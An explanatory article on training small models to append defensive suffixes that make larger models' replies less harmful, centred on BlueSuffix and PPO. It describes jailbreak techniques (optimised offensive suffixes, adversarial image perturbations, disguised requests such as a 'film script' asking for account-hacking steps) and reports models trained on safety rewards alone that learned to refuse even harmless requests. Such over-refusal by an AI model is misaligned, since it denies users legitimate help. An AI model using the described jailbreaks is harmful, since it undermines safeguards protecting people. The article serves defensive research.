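# Learned defensive prompt suffixes: training a small model to make a larger model's replies less harmful

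## What a learned defensive suffix is

A learned defensive suffix is a short piece of text that a small language model adds to the end of a user's prompt so that a larger language model replies less harmfully. The small model, called the suffix generator, writes a new suffix for each prompt. It learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries a suffix, receives a score, and becomes more likely to write suffixes like the ones that scored well. The larger model, called the target model, keeps the same weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves.

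Few researchers have built exactly this. The closest match is *BlueSuffix* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a defence for models that read images as well as text. In *Tiny Refinements Elicit Resilience*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2024) trained a "sentinel model" that adds fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the prompt.

### One prompt through the system

Liu and colleagues print several examples in which the target was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. In one, an attacking model wrote a demand for an explanation of why homosexuality is wrong, then of why it is right, which breaks off mid-sentence. When GPT-3.5-Turbo received this text alone, its reply began by calling homosexuality a sin, and a toxicity classifier gave the reply a 96.8% probability of being toxic. In the defended version, the sentinel first continued the text with words that included "which I first came across", and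 GPT-3.5-Turbo received the text and its continuation as a single prompt. This time it offered a definition of homosexuality, and the classifier gave the reply a 0.1% probability of being toxic.

That suffix contains no request for safety and no mention of harm. Another suffix from the same set contains the phrase "not to be confused with her here", and the target replied that the request looked like nonsense. Suffixes of this kind seem to work by diverting the target from what the attacker wants. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues describe the suffixes in BlueSuffix as hints or reminders, and on harmless questions these steer the target towards an answer. A learned suffix may or may not make sense to a human reader, because training favours whatever text improves the score.

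In symbols, the generator π reads the user's prompt x and produces a suffix s, and the target F reads the two joined together and produces a reply y:

s ~ π(· | x), then y ~ F(x ‖ s)

The sign ‖ means "joined to", and ~ means "drawn at random from". At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can get different suffixes on different occasions. The generator can therefore be thought of as a probability distribution over suffixes, given a prompt. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is the suffix, and training makes some suffixes more probable and others less.

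During training, a third model, the judge, scores how harmful the reply y is, and the generator's reward comes from that score. After training, only the generator and the target run when a user types something, though researchers use a judge again to measure how well the defence works. The generator can be very small by current standards. Both teams started from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose smallest version has about 137 million weights. Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the targets Liu and colleagues used, has roughly fifty times as many.

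### Why protect a model through its input

Further training is the more direct way to make a model safer, but many people who deploy a model cannot train it because they use it through an API. An API takes in text and returns text, while the weights stay on the provider's machines. Liu and colleagues give GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of models used this way. They also argue that retraining a model the size of Llama-2-70B costs too much for most purposes, even for people who have the weights.

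Retraining a model has other drawbacks besides cost. Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, warn of catastrophic forgetting, where new training damages abilities the model already had. They also note that different services need different guardrails, which are easier to set up outside the model than inside it. Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, observe that a defence tied to one model's internals needs expensive adaptation each time a new model comes out. A suffix generator might work with new models unchanged. Zhao and colleagues trained theirs only on replies from LLaVA, an open model, and then used it with other models, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, without retraining it.

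A deployer could instead check each reply before sending it. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) object that the deployer might have to generate many replies before one passes, and that possibly none will. This objection is much weaker if the deployer is willing to send a stock refusal whenever a reply fails.

A defence that works on the prompt cannot protect against an attacker who can fine-tune the target model or tamper with its internal state, because that attacker does not have to go through the prompt. Reš and colleagues exclude such attackers from their claims, and the same exclusion applies to suffixes.

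### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a harmful reply that the model would otherwise refuse to give. Many jailbreaks are ordinary prose that hides its purpose with vague wording, complicated structure or length. Others come from automated search. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, for instance, looks for a string of tokens that breaks the model's refusal when appended to a request. This string is an offensive suffix, the opposite of a defensive one. In an iterative attack, the attacker sends a prompt, reads the refusal, adjusts the wording and tries again.

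Some models have become harder to jailbreak, while others remain easy. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found weaknesses in every system it tested. For certain kinds of malicious request, though, two models released six months apart differed 40-fold in the effort experts needed to jailbreak them. The research organisation FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models, and the costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack that FAR.AI ran, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. An added layer of defence is plausibly most useful to deployers of the weaker models.

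The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts that draw a reply judged harmful. When Zhao and colleagues attacked an undefended LLaVA with manipulated images and a set of 40 malicious instructions, 23 of the 40 replies were judged harmful, an ASR of 57.5%. With so few instructions, each reply changes the ASR by 2.5 percentage points.

Suffix methods need a way to judge which replies are harmful, and Reš and colleagues compare the options. Human readers are often the most faithful judges, but they are slow and expensive. Searching replies for stock phrases is cheap but highly unreliable. The suffix methods rely on a second language model, which scales well and picks up more of the meaning than a phrase search. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o sort replies into harmful and benign. Liu and colleagues mostly used a smaller classifier trained to detect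 hate speech, so "harmful" covers much less in their experiments. For example, a reply that politely explains how to commit fraud could pass a hate-speech test.

The two teams' results are therefore not on a common scale, and the problem is widespread. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on success rates that measure different things, or measure them badly. Reš and colleagues likewise find no agreed standard for what counts as a successful jailbreak. An ASR is most informative when compared with another from the same study, obtained with the same attacks and judge.

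### What sets a suffix apart from other input defences

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation. It can include safety instructions, such as to put safety before helpfulness, but it is normally the same for every user. The suffix generator reads each prompt and writes a suffix specific to it. Some researchers have also searched for one fixed suffix to attach to every prompt, an approach that needs no generator once the search is done.

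An input filter classifies each prompt and blocks those that fail, so they never reach the target. Zhao and colleagues count this as a weakness, since a detector can only reject, whereas a target with a good suffix can recognise a harmful request and explain why it will not help. However, a suffix generator alters every prompt, including the harmless ones that make up most of what a public service receives, while a filter leaves the prompts it accepts unchanged. If the suffixes make ordinary answers slightly worse, that affects every user.

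A full rewrite replaces the user's text. Kaneko and colleagues train small models, one with 410 million weights, to do this. They first teach the rewriter to recover the plain harmful request from its jailbroken version, then use reinforcement learning so that the target refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones. Rewriting can remove the attacker's disguise, which no suffix can do because a suffix leaves all the attacker's words in the prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the extended prompt may still be dangerous and aim for additions that lead the target to ignore what came before.

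However, Zhao and colleagues noticed that their rewriting step sometimes made a jailbreak stronger when used without the suffix generator. In their full method, BlueSuffix, a large model such as GPT-4o rewrites the prompt, a separate program cleans the image, and the generator then writes a suffix for the rewritten text. Its headline results come from all three steps together, so they can't be credited to the suffix alone.

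Terminology in this area is loose. Liu and colleagues call their sentinel a "prefix" module because it sits in front of the target model, but the text it writes is a suffix because it comes after the user's prompt.

### Origin in automated red-teaming

The method began as a way of attacking models. Red-teaming means taking the adversary's side to find a system's weaknesses, and *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to American military simulations of the 1960s. Red-teaming of language models was at first mostly manual. Anthropic released 38,961 manual attacks in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022).

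Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used one language model to write test questions for a chatbot with 280 billion weights. A classifier estimated whether each answer was offensive. Asking the first model for a list of questions produced half a million, of which 3.7% drew an offensive answer. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the question-writer on the classifier's output. In the most aggressive setting, more than 40% of its questions drew an offensive answer.

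That is already the three-model arrangement of a learned suffix, with a writer, a target and a judge. Hong and colleagues kept it, used GPT-2 as the writer, and added rewards for novelty so that the attacks would not all look alike. They describe the attacking model as a policy and write the basic goal of its training, before those additions, as

maximise E[ R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

E is the average over prompts and replies, and R(y) is high when the reply y is harmful. The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the policy π moves away from the reference policy π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before training. The coefficient β sets the weight of this penalty.

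Zhao and colleagues train their suffix generator on a formula of the same form, except that R is now 1 for a benign reply and 0 for a harmful one. Liu and colleagues keep R as a measure of toxicity and minimise it, which has the same effect. Both methods still penalise KL divergence, so only the reward has changed sign.

The change of sign makes the job harder in ways that the formula does not show. A red-team model can write any prompt, but a suffix generator has to work with the prompt it receives. Perez and colleagues point out that their test questions need not be perfect, as long as a few among thousands or millions expose a fault. A defence has to be more reliable, because an attacker can exploit the few prompts in thousands on which it fails.

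### Learning from another model's reply

Kaneko and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance which rewritten prompts best balance safety and usefulness. There are therefore no correct examples for ordinary supervised training, and the system has to find good prompts by trying them on the target. The same is true of suffixes, because a program can score a suffix only by its effect on the target's reply.

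The generator also learns very little from each attempt, because it receives only one number for the whole suffix. If a 20-token suffix scores 1, the score does not show which tokens mattered, and if every suffix tried on a difficult jailbreak scores 0, the scores do not show which came closest. Calculating how a small change to the suffix would change the score requires full access to the target and the judge, which an API does not give. Even with open models, as Liu and colleagues explain, each model converts its output into text and the next converts that text back into tokens, and the calculation cannot pass through that step.

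The score is also noisy. The target samples its replies at random, so a useless suffix will sometimes precede a harmless answer, and the judge scores some replies incorrectly. A higher score can come from a better suffix, a lucky sample or a judging error, and the generator receives the same reward in all three cases.

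## How the suffix generator is trained

One noisy score per suffix gives the generator little information, but it can learn by trying many suffixes and comparing their scores. In Zhao and colleagues' BlueSuffix, GPT-2 writes a suffix for each training prompt, LLaVA replies, and GPT-4o marks the reply as benign or harmful. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy, then adjusts GPT-2's weights to make successful suffixes more likely.

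### The training prompts and the two purifiers

The training prompts are all attacks. Zhao and colleagues started from MM-SafetyBench, a set of 1,680 questions on 13 topics such as illegal activity, fraud and privacy violation. They strengthened the questions with the Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt attack (BAP), which alters both the text and the picture in a prompt. BAP uses ChatGPT to reword the question into a more effective jailbreak. It also adds a universal perturbation to the picture, which is a single pattern of pixel changes that makes the model more likely to comply across many different questions.

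An attacker needs a model's weights to compute such a pattern. The suffix generator never uses the target's weights, but a defender who wants BAP images for training has to compute them on an open model. In their tests, Zhao and colleagues similarly attacked the closed Gemini model with images computed on LLaVA and other open models.

Before an attack reaches the generator, two programs that Zhao and colleagues call purifiers process it. The image purifier is an existing diffusion model, a network that produces pictures by removing noise. It first adds random noise to the picture in small steps:

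v_k = √α_k · v_(k−1) + √(1 − α_k) · ε

Here v_k is the picture after k steps, ε is random noise, and α_k, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the previous picture is kept. After enough steps, the noise hides the attacker's pattern. The model then removes the noise step by step, leaving a picture that looks almost the same as the original to a person.

The text purifier is GPT-4o, instructed to rewrite the prompt in more detail without changing its meaning. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the rewritten prompt repeats the jailbreak and then adds an emphatic warning that it may contain malicious queries. The target therefore gets a warning before the generator adds anything. The open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct worked about as well as GPT-4o as the purifier.

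Both purifiers stay fixed while the generator trains. Zhao and colleagues say the purifiers help training by weakening the jailbreaks first. A generator trained without them also defended well but tended to damage answers to harmless prompts more, though the paper gives no figures for this comparison. This is possibly because defeating a full-strength jailbreak takes a less targeted suffix, which also disturbs ordinary answers. Weakened jailbreaks may also be easier to learn from, since the generator has nothing to compare when every suffix fails on a prompt.

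### The algorithm line by line

The algorithm takes as inputs the purified pairs of picture and text, the target F, the judge J, the generator π, its frozen copy π_ref, the number of epochs N and the penalty weight β. An epoch is one round of the outer loop. With v for the picture and x for the text, and with the target's internal parts left out, the procedure is:

```
repeat N times:
    for each training pair (v, x):
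        s ~ π(· | x)
        y ~ F(v, x ‖ s)
        R(y) = J(y)
    update π to maximise E[ R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]
```

In the first step of the inner loop, GPT-2 reads the rewritten text and samples a suffix s of fixed length. Because the length is fixed, some suffixes may continue after the reminder is complete or break off mid-sentence.

The generator produces only one suffix per prompt in each training round. This matches how the defence works in use, since Zhao and colleagues assume that the defender has a single chance to clean up an input and cannot try several suffixes and keep the best.

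Next, the program appends the suffix to the text and sends the text and the picture to LLaVA. LLaVA's image encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a connecting layer passes these to a language model, which combines them with the text and writes the reply y. GPT-4o then judges the reply, and the reward R(y) is either 1 or 0, with no partial credit for a mildly harmful reply.

The last line updates the generator, using the red-teaming formula with the reward reversed as the objective. PPO moves the weights a limited distance in a direction that should raise this objective. Zhao and colleagues write the update as an "argmax", though a literal argmax would find the best possible generator in one step. The next round collects fresh suffixes from the updated generator.

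### What the generator can learn about the picture

The algorithm uses the picture v only when the target replies. GPT-2 cannot read images, so its suffix depends only on the text x. If two users send the same text with different pictures, one harmless and one built to cause a jailbreak, the generator draws their suffixes from the same distribution.

The picture can still affect training through the reward. If a doctored picture makes LLaVA comply despite a suffix, the score is 0 and that suffix becomes less probable for that text. Over many rounds, the generator can learn which suffixes tend to stop LLaVA from complying when similar prompts come with pictures like those used in training. This might work quite well against BAP, whose universal pattern is much the same each time. It should work less well when the danger comes from what a particular picture shows, because the right suffix then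 depends on the picture, which the generator cannot process.

Zhao and colleagues make the stronger claim that the generator uses information from the picture and text together. They support it with mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For 50 purified attacks that LLaVA already answered safely, they estimated a mutual information of 4.37 between LLaVA's output and the picture and text combined. Adding the suffix to the inputs raised the estimate to 4.47.

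That is weak evidence, because adding another input can never lower the true mutual information for a given set of outputs. Some rise is therefore likely even if the suffix has nothing to do with the picture. The rise is also small for an estimate from 50 examples. Under this design, once the text is known, the suffix carries no further information about the picture that came with it.

### Learning without a path through the target

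Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error through every operation that led to it and calculates how each weight contributed. Here the text that passes between the models blocks that calculation. Policy-gradient methods avoid the problem by changing each suffix's probability without calculating how a small change in its wording would change the score.

Let θ stand for GPT-2's weights and R(s) for the average score that the target and judge produce when the suffix is s. For one prompt x, and leaving out the KL penalty for now, the quantity to raise is

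Σ_s π_θ(s | x) · R(s),

a sum over all possible suffixes of each suffix's probability times its score. Changing θ changes the probabilities. It does not change R(s) for any particular suffix, because the target and the judge do not depend on GPT-2's weights. The gradient, which is the direction in which to move the weights for the fastest increase, is therefore

Σ_s R(s) · ∇π_θ(s | x).

Nobody can compute this sum directly. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10^94 possible suffixes of 20 tokens. However, the rules of calculus give ∇π = π · ∇log π, and substituting this turns the sum into an average over suffixes that the generator itself samples:

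E[ R(s) · ∇log π_θ(s | x) ].

A few samples give an estimate of the average. The term ∇log π_θ(s | x) is the direction to move the weights to make the suffix s more probable, and calculating it requires backpropagation through GPT-2 only. The score multiplies this term, so a score of 1 moves the weights in that direction and a score of 0 leaves them unchanged. The method would therefore work the same way if the target were a closed API or if a panel of people did the judging.

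*A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the estimator in its more general form,

ĝ = Ê_t[ ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) · Â_t ].

In this formula, the action a_t is the next token, and the state s_t is the prompt plus the tokens chosen so far (s alone meant a suffix above). The hats mark estimates from samples. The advantage Â_t replaces the raw score and measures how much better the result was than expected.

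### One update with four suffixes

Suppose the generator writes four suffixes for the same prompt, and they score 1, 0, 1 and 1. The average score, 0.75, is called the baseline, and subtracting it from each score gives the advantages. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the generator can write only these four suffixes, that each starts with a probability of 25%, and that the update takes a step of size 1 along the gradient.

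| Suffix | Score | Advantage | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | +0.25 | 25% | 26.5% |
| Second | 0 | −0.75 | 25% | 20.6% |
| Third | 1 | +0.25 | 25% | 26.5% |
| Fourth | 1 | +0.25 | 25% | 26.5% |

The failed suffix loses about four and a half percentage points, and the three successful ones share the gain. A real generator also uses the same weights for every suffix, so an update that makes one suffix more likely tends to make similarly worded suffixes more likely too, and has a similar effect on similar prompts. This could let the generator handle prompts that were not in its training data.

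The baseline matters most when the scores differ little. If all four suffixes had scored 1, training on the raw scores would have raised the probability of all four simply because the generator had sampled them. With a baseline of 1, every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. A baseline fixed in advance makes each update less noisy. It doesn't change the average direction of the updates, because the effects it removes would cancel out over many samples.

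Noise remains a problem. If all four suffixes were equally good and each worked 75% of the time, the most likely result would be three successes and one failure. The update would then lower the probability of the suffix that failed, even though it was as good as the others. Only repetition corrects this, because over many rounds each suffix fails by chance about equally often.

### What PPO adds

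In the BlueSuffix algorithm, each prompt gets one suffix per round, so a batch mixes suffixes for different prompts. LLaVA may refuse an easy prompt whatever text follows it, so a useless suffix would score 1 and beat a flat baseline of 0.75. A good suffix for a very hard prompt might fail most of the time and be penalized for it.

PPO deals with this by training a second predictor, called a value function, alongside the policy. The value function predicts the final score from the prompt and the tokens written so far. PPO implementations use it to estimate the advantages, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes. If it predicts 0.98 for the easy prompt and 0.1 for the hard one, a score of 1 gives an advantage of 0.02 on the easy prompt and 0.9 on the hard one.

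The value function can also help divide credit among the tokens of a suffix. If the predicted score is 0.6 before a token and 0.8 after it, that token receives most of the credit for the rise. This partly makes up for having only one score for the whole suffix, but the division is only as accurate as the predictions. Zhao and colleagues say they use PPO but do not describe their value function.

PPO's second addition concerns reuse. Each score costs a reply from the target and a verdict from the judge, so it would be wasteful to use it for a single small step. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes an iteration in two stages: the current policy first collects a set of data, and an inner loop then uses that data to optimise both the policy and the value function. After the first step of the inner loop, though, the generator is no longer quite the one that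 wrote the suffixes. PPO keeps track of the difference with a ratio for each token,

r_t = π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t).

A ratio of 1.5 means that the token is now one and a half times as probable as when the generator sampled it. The simplest objective would be to maximise r_t · Â_t, but *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, warns that this leads to excessively large updates. An optimiser could keep raising the probability of a token that happened to do well once. PPO instead maximises the average of

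min( r_t · Â_t, clip(r_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â_t ).

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. ε is often set to 0.2. For example, a token from one of the successful suffixes above has an advantage of +0.25. As its ratio rises from 1 to 1.2, its contribution to the objective rises from 0.25 to 0.30. Raising the token's probability further leaves its contribution at 0.30.

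For a token from the failed suffix, with an advantage of −0.75, the objective stops improving once the ratio falls to 0.8. If the ratio has instead risen to 1.3, making the token more probable, the unclipped value is −0.975 and the clipped value is −0.90. The objective uses the lower value, −0.975, so the penalty keeps growing with the ratio and training still pushes the token's probability down. The 2017 paper calls the objective a pessimistic bound because it ignores changes in the ratio beyond the clipping limits when they would improve the objective, but counts them when they would worsen it.

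Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratios further but does not strictly limit them. An update for one token can still push another token's ratio outside the range, because all the tokens' probabilities depend on the same weights. Trust Region Policy Optimization, PPO's predecessor, enforced a limit more directly but required more computation.

The limit also applies to each update separately, so a token whose probability rose by 20% in each of ten successive updates would end up about six times as probable as at the start. Over hundreds of updates, clipping alone would let the generator become very different from the GPT-2 model it started as.

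### Where the KL penalty enters

The KL penalty compares the generator with the frozen copy from before training, however many updates have passed. A standard way to apply it, used in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), is to deduct it from the reward. For a single suffix the adjusted reward is

R(y) − β · log( π(s | x) / π_ref(s | x) ).

The logarithm is positive when the generator gives the suffix a higher probability than the frozen copy of the original GPT-2 does. Suppose β is 0.1, a suffix has scored 1, and its log-ratio is 2. The generator is then e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the frozen copy to write this suffix. The deduction is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the reward falls from 1 to 0.8. A failed suffix with the same log-ratio would receive −0.2.

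In the example with four suffixes, suppose this deduction applies to the first one and the other three have log-ratios of zero. The rewards become 0.8, 0, 1 and 1, with an average of 0.7. The first suffix has an advantage of +0.1, and the other two successful ones have +0.3 each. Training still makes the first suffix more probable, but gives it a third of the weight that each of those two gets.

The log-ratio of a single suffix can be negative, in which case subtracting it raises the reward slightly. Its average over suffixes sampled from the generator is the KL divergence, which is never negative. Subtracting β times the log-ratio from each reward therefore gives, on average, the objective in the last line of the BlueSuffix algorithm.

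The 2019 paper either keeps β constant or adjusts it during training to hold the divergence near a chosen value. Zhao and colleagues describe β only as a coefficient that balances reward against closeness to the reference policy.

### The reported run

Zhao and colleagues trained the generator with a batch size of 32, using LLaVA-v1.5-7B as the only target. Each update on a new batch therefore needs 32 suffixes, 32 replies from LLaVA and 32 verdicts from GPT-4o. PPO's inner loop may go over the batch several times without needing new replies or verdicts. The algorithm takes purified pairs as input, so the purifiers need to process each prompt only once if their output is stored, and they don't have to run during updates. LLaVA is far larger than GPT-2, so generating the replies probably takes more compute than the updates themselves.

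Training ran for about 300 epochs, but the paper does not specify whether an epoch was a single batch or a full pass through the data. The algorithm as printed updates the generator once after going through all n training pairs. If n was a single batch of 32, then 300 epochs took 9,600 replies and as many verdicts. If an epoch was a full pass through all 1,680 questions, they took 504,000 of each, more than fifty times as many. This greatly affects the cost for anyone paying for GPT-4o by the call.

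Training was set to stop once the expected safety score, the average of the zeros and ones, passed 0.95. In a batch of 32, that means at most one harmful reply. A single batch would be an unreliable test, because a generator with a true success rate of 90% would pass about one time in six, and almost certainly at least once over hundreds of batches. Averaging over many batches would avoid this, but Zhao and colleagues do not say how they calculated the score.

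Zhao and colleagues also do not report the value of β or the length of the suffix in the paper or on the project's web page, though they have released the code publicly. Anyone repeating the work would need both numbers. Length affects the penalty because a suffix's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. With the same β, a suffix twice as long can incur about twice the penalty for the same change per token.

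A more serious uncertainty is which topics the training data covered. In the final version of the paper, from 2025, Zhao and colleagues say that they used BAP prompts on all 13 topics of MM-SafetyBench. In the first version, from October 2024, they say that they used only the "financial advice" topic and applied the generator to the other topics to see whether it generalised. Both versions report the same batch size, stopping rule and number of epochs, and the same attack success rates against BAP on LLaVA, to two decimal places, for all 13 topics. Two separately trained generators would be very unlikely to match so exactly, which suggests that there was only one generator and that one of the descriptions is wrong.

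The description in the final version is easier to believe. On financial advice, undefended LLaVA gave a harmful reply to only 4.19% of the BAP prompts. Its average safety score on that topic was therefore about 0.96 without any suffix, which already passes the threshold for stopping, so it is hard to see what 300 epochs of training would have achieved. However, the score may have started lower on the purified prompts, since Zhao and colleagues noticed that rewriting could make the financial prompts more dangerous. They also describe the training prompts as "hard", which might mean that they left out the easy ones.

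If the generator did train on all 13 topics, MM-SafetyBench tested it on topics from its training, and quite possibly on the same questions. Neither version mentions setting any of the 1,680 questions aside for testing. The tests on other sets of prompts would then be fairer.

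## What the reward measures

Training pushes the generator towards whatever raises its reward, even if that doesn't improve the target's replies. In BlueSuffix the reward is a yes-or-no judgement of whether the reply is harmful. Other designs use a graded score or combine separate scores for safety and usefulness. The choice of reward affects how much the generator can learn from each reply and how the defence treats harmless prompts.

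### Yes-or-no verdicts

The yes-or-no reward matches the usual measure of success, the attack success rate (ASR), because the average reward on a set of attacks is one minus the ASR under the same judge. However, a vague hint about tax evasion scores the same as full instructions for building a weapon, and a bare refusal scores the same as a helpful, harmless explanation.

The reward also carries less information as training succeeds. When half the suffixes work, a batch of 32 has about 16 successes and 16 failures to compare. At a 95% pass rate, the level at which Zhao and colleagues planned to stop, a batch has only 1.6 failures on average. With a baseline of 0.95, each failure has an advantage of −0.95 and each success +0.05, so one or two failed suffixes account for about half of the total absolute advantage in the batch. If one of those failures was an unlucky sample or a judging error,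 much of the update to the generator's weights goes in the wrong direction. About one batch in five contains no failures, and at a 99% pass rate nearly three in four contain none.

Very hard prompts cause the opposite problem because every suffix scores 0 on them. Larger batches would give a better mix of scores, but choosing training prompts on which suffixes only sometimes work may take less compute.

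### Graded scores

A graded score, such as the toxicity probability that Liu and colleagues use, can rank failures. Suppose four suffixes for a hard prompt produce replies with toxicity scores of 0.97, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. A yes-or-no judge would probably call all four replies harmful. If the reward is one minus the toxicity score, the average reward is about 0.18 and the last suffix has an advantage of about +0.22. Training can then make that suffix more likely, even though it has not yet produced a harmless reply.

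The classifier's probability reflects how confident it is that a reply is toxic, not how much harm the reply could do. Averaging can also hide rare failures. A suffix whose replies all score 0.01 has the same average as one whose replies score 0 in 99 cases and 1 in the hundredth, but only the second produces a clearly toxic reply.

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses a graded score that covers more kinds of harm. An automated moderation service rates each answer from 0 to 1 on topics such as harassment, hate and violence, and the reward is one minus the highest rating. An answer rated 0.05 for hate and 0.6 for violence gets a reward of 0.4. If every rating is below 0.1, the answer gets the full reward of 1, so training does not push for even blander answers. Kim and colleagues train the answering model itself, but a suffix method could use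 the same score because the score depends only on the answer.

### Over-refusal

These scores all measure harm, so a reply can earn the top score without helping the person who asked. This matters most when every training prompt is an attack, as in BlueSuffix, because a suffix that makes the target refuse everything then earns the full reward of 1.

Adding harmless prompts helps only if the reward also changes, because a judge that checks only for harm will still accept every refusal. The table shows the average reward for three patterns of behaviour, assuming that the target always behaves as described. In the last two columns, half the prompts are harmless.

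| What the target does with the suffixes | All prompts harmful | Half harmless, judge checks only harm | Half harmless, refusing those scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Refuses only harmful requests | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The desired behaviour earns more than refusing everything only in the last column. The share of harmful prompts also matters. If 90% of the prompts are harmful, refusing everything earns an average of 0.9 even when refusals of harmless prompts score 0, so learning to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones adds little.

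The generator can reach the top score in two ways. It can learn to write different suffixes for harmful and harmless prompts, which is difficult when a jailbreak looks like an ordinary request. Or it can write a suffix reminding the target model to check whether the request is harmful and answer it if it isn't, which leaves the decision to the larger and usually more capable model.

Experiments with answering models show that safety training can teach a model to refuse too much. When Kim and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts with a safety reward, the reward soon levelled off, the replies became much shorter, and the model refused even harmless requests. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), a small Qwen model trained on a safety score alone became almost perfectly safe by refusing an extremely high share of prompts. A reward that also penalised excessive refusals avoided this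 and still raised the model's safety score from about 60 to over 97.

A suffix generator has less control because it can influence the target only through text. But a suffix that asks for a refusal is short and probably easy to find, and the reward in BlueSuffix doesn't discourage it. However, Zhao and colleagues measured only a modest loss on harmless prompts, so training on attacks alone does not always lead the model to refuse everything.

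### Adding safety and usefulness together

A direct remedy is to score usefulness as well. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Capability and Robustness of Large Language Models*, did this with a rewriting method. Their refiner, based on a model with about 2 billion weights, rewrites each prompt before the target sees it. They first taught it to rewrite from examples, then trained it with PPO on a mixture of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts. The reward is

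R(x, y) = λ · R_q(x, y) + (1 − λ) · R_s(x, y),

where x is the user's original prompt and y is the target's reply to the rewritten one. R_q is a quality score from a reward model, which is a model trained to predict how good people would find a reply. R_s is a safety score based on the probability that another model, LlamaGuard-2, gives to the word "safe". Because R_q compares the reply with the original prompt, a rewrite that changes the question should lower the score.

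Huang and colleagues set λ to 0.5, but equal weights do not guarantee that safety and quality affect the reward equally. The safety scores of two replies can differ by at most 1, so one extra point of quality adds at least as much to the reward as changing a certainly unsafe reply to a certainly safe one. The quality score has no such limit, and its average in their tests ranged from about 1.5 to 5.6, depending on the target, the method and the prompts. The formula also applies the quality score to jailbreaks, where a reward model may give a higher score to a reply that does what the attacker asked.

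One of the paper's examples shows the tension. A jailbreak asked for a film script with detailed steps for breaking into a celebrity's social media account, and told the target model how to begin its reply. The refiner's version removed that instruction but still asked for a comprehensive tutorial on hacking an account, adding only that the instructions should be "accurate, coherent, and safe".

The refiner reduced the attack success rate on all four target models. Huang and colleagues disguised 50 harmful requests using three or four attack methods, depending on the target. A reply counted as a successful jailbreak only if GPT-3.5-Turbo scored it 10 out of 10, the worst possible score.

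| Target | ASR with no defence | ASR after supervised training only | ASR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 71.5% | 41.0% | 42.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 24.0% | 18.5% | 10.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.0% | 32.0% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 5.3% | 3.3% |

On Vicuna, reinforcement learning made replies no safer than training on supervised examples alone. On Llama-2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, it did make them safer, but most of the improvement was against one attack, ReNeLLM, which hides a harmful request inside a task such as completing code or filling in a table. Simple paraphrasing by GPT-3.5-Turbo gave a lower average attack success rate than the refiner on every target model, but it usually made replies to ordinary prompts worse.

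The refiner usually improved replies to ordinary instructions. On AlpacaEval, a set of such instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo's win rate against a version of GPT-4 rose from 11.6% to 16.2%, and GPT-4o's rose from 47.9% to 55.4%. The replies grew longer, by about half for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Automated judges often favour long replies, so length may explain part of the improvement.

Huang and colleagues also used the same prompts and rewards to train the target models directly. The average attack success rate was then 69.0% for Vicuna, barely below its rate without a defence, and 30.0% for Llama-2, worse than with no training. The same reward can therefore have quite different effects depending on which model it trains. One plausible reason is that rewriting a prompt disrupts a carefully built jailbreak whatever the reward, while training the target on a quality score may make it more willing to comply.

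*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) illustrates another difficulty with weights. It describes training for an answering model that can look up safety rules. On sensitive prompts, a safe answer earns 0.5 for safety, and an answer that complies earns 1.0 for compliance. If the two scores are added, an unsafe answer that complies earns 1.0, while a safe refusal earns only 0.5. Harmful prompts have no compliance score, and a safe answer to one earns 1.5.

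### Separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts

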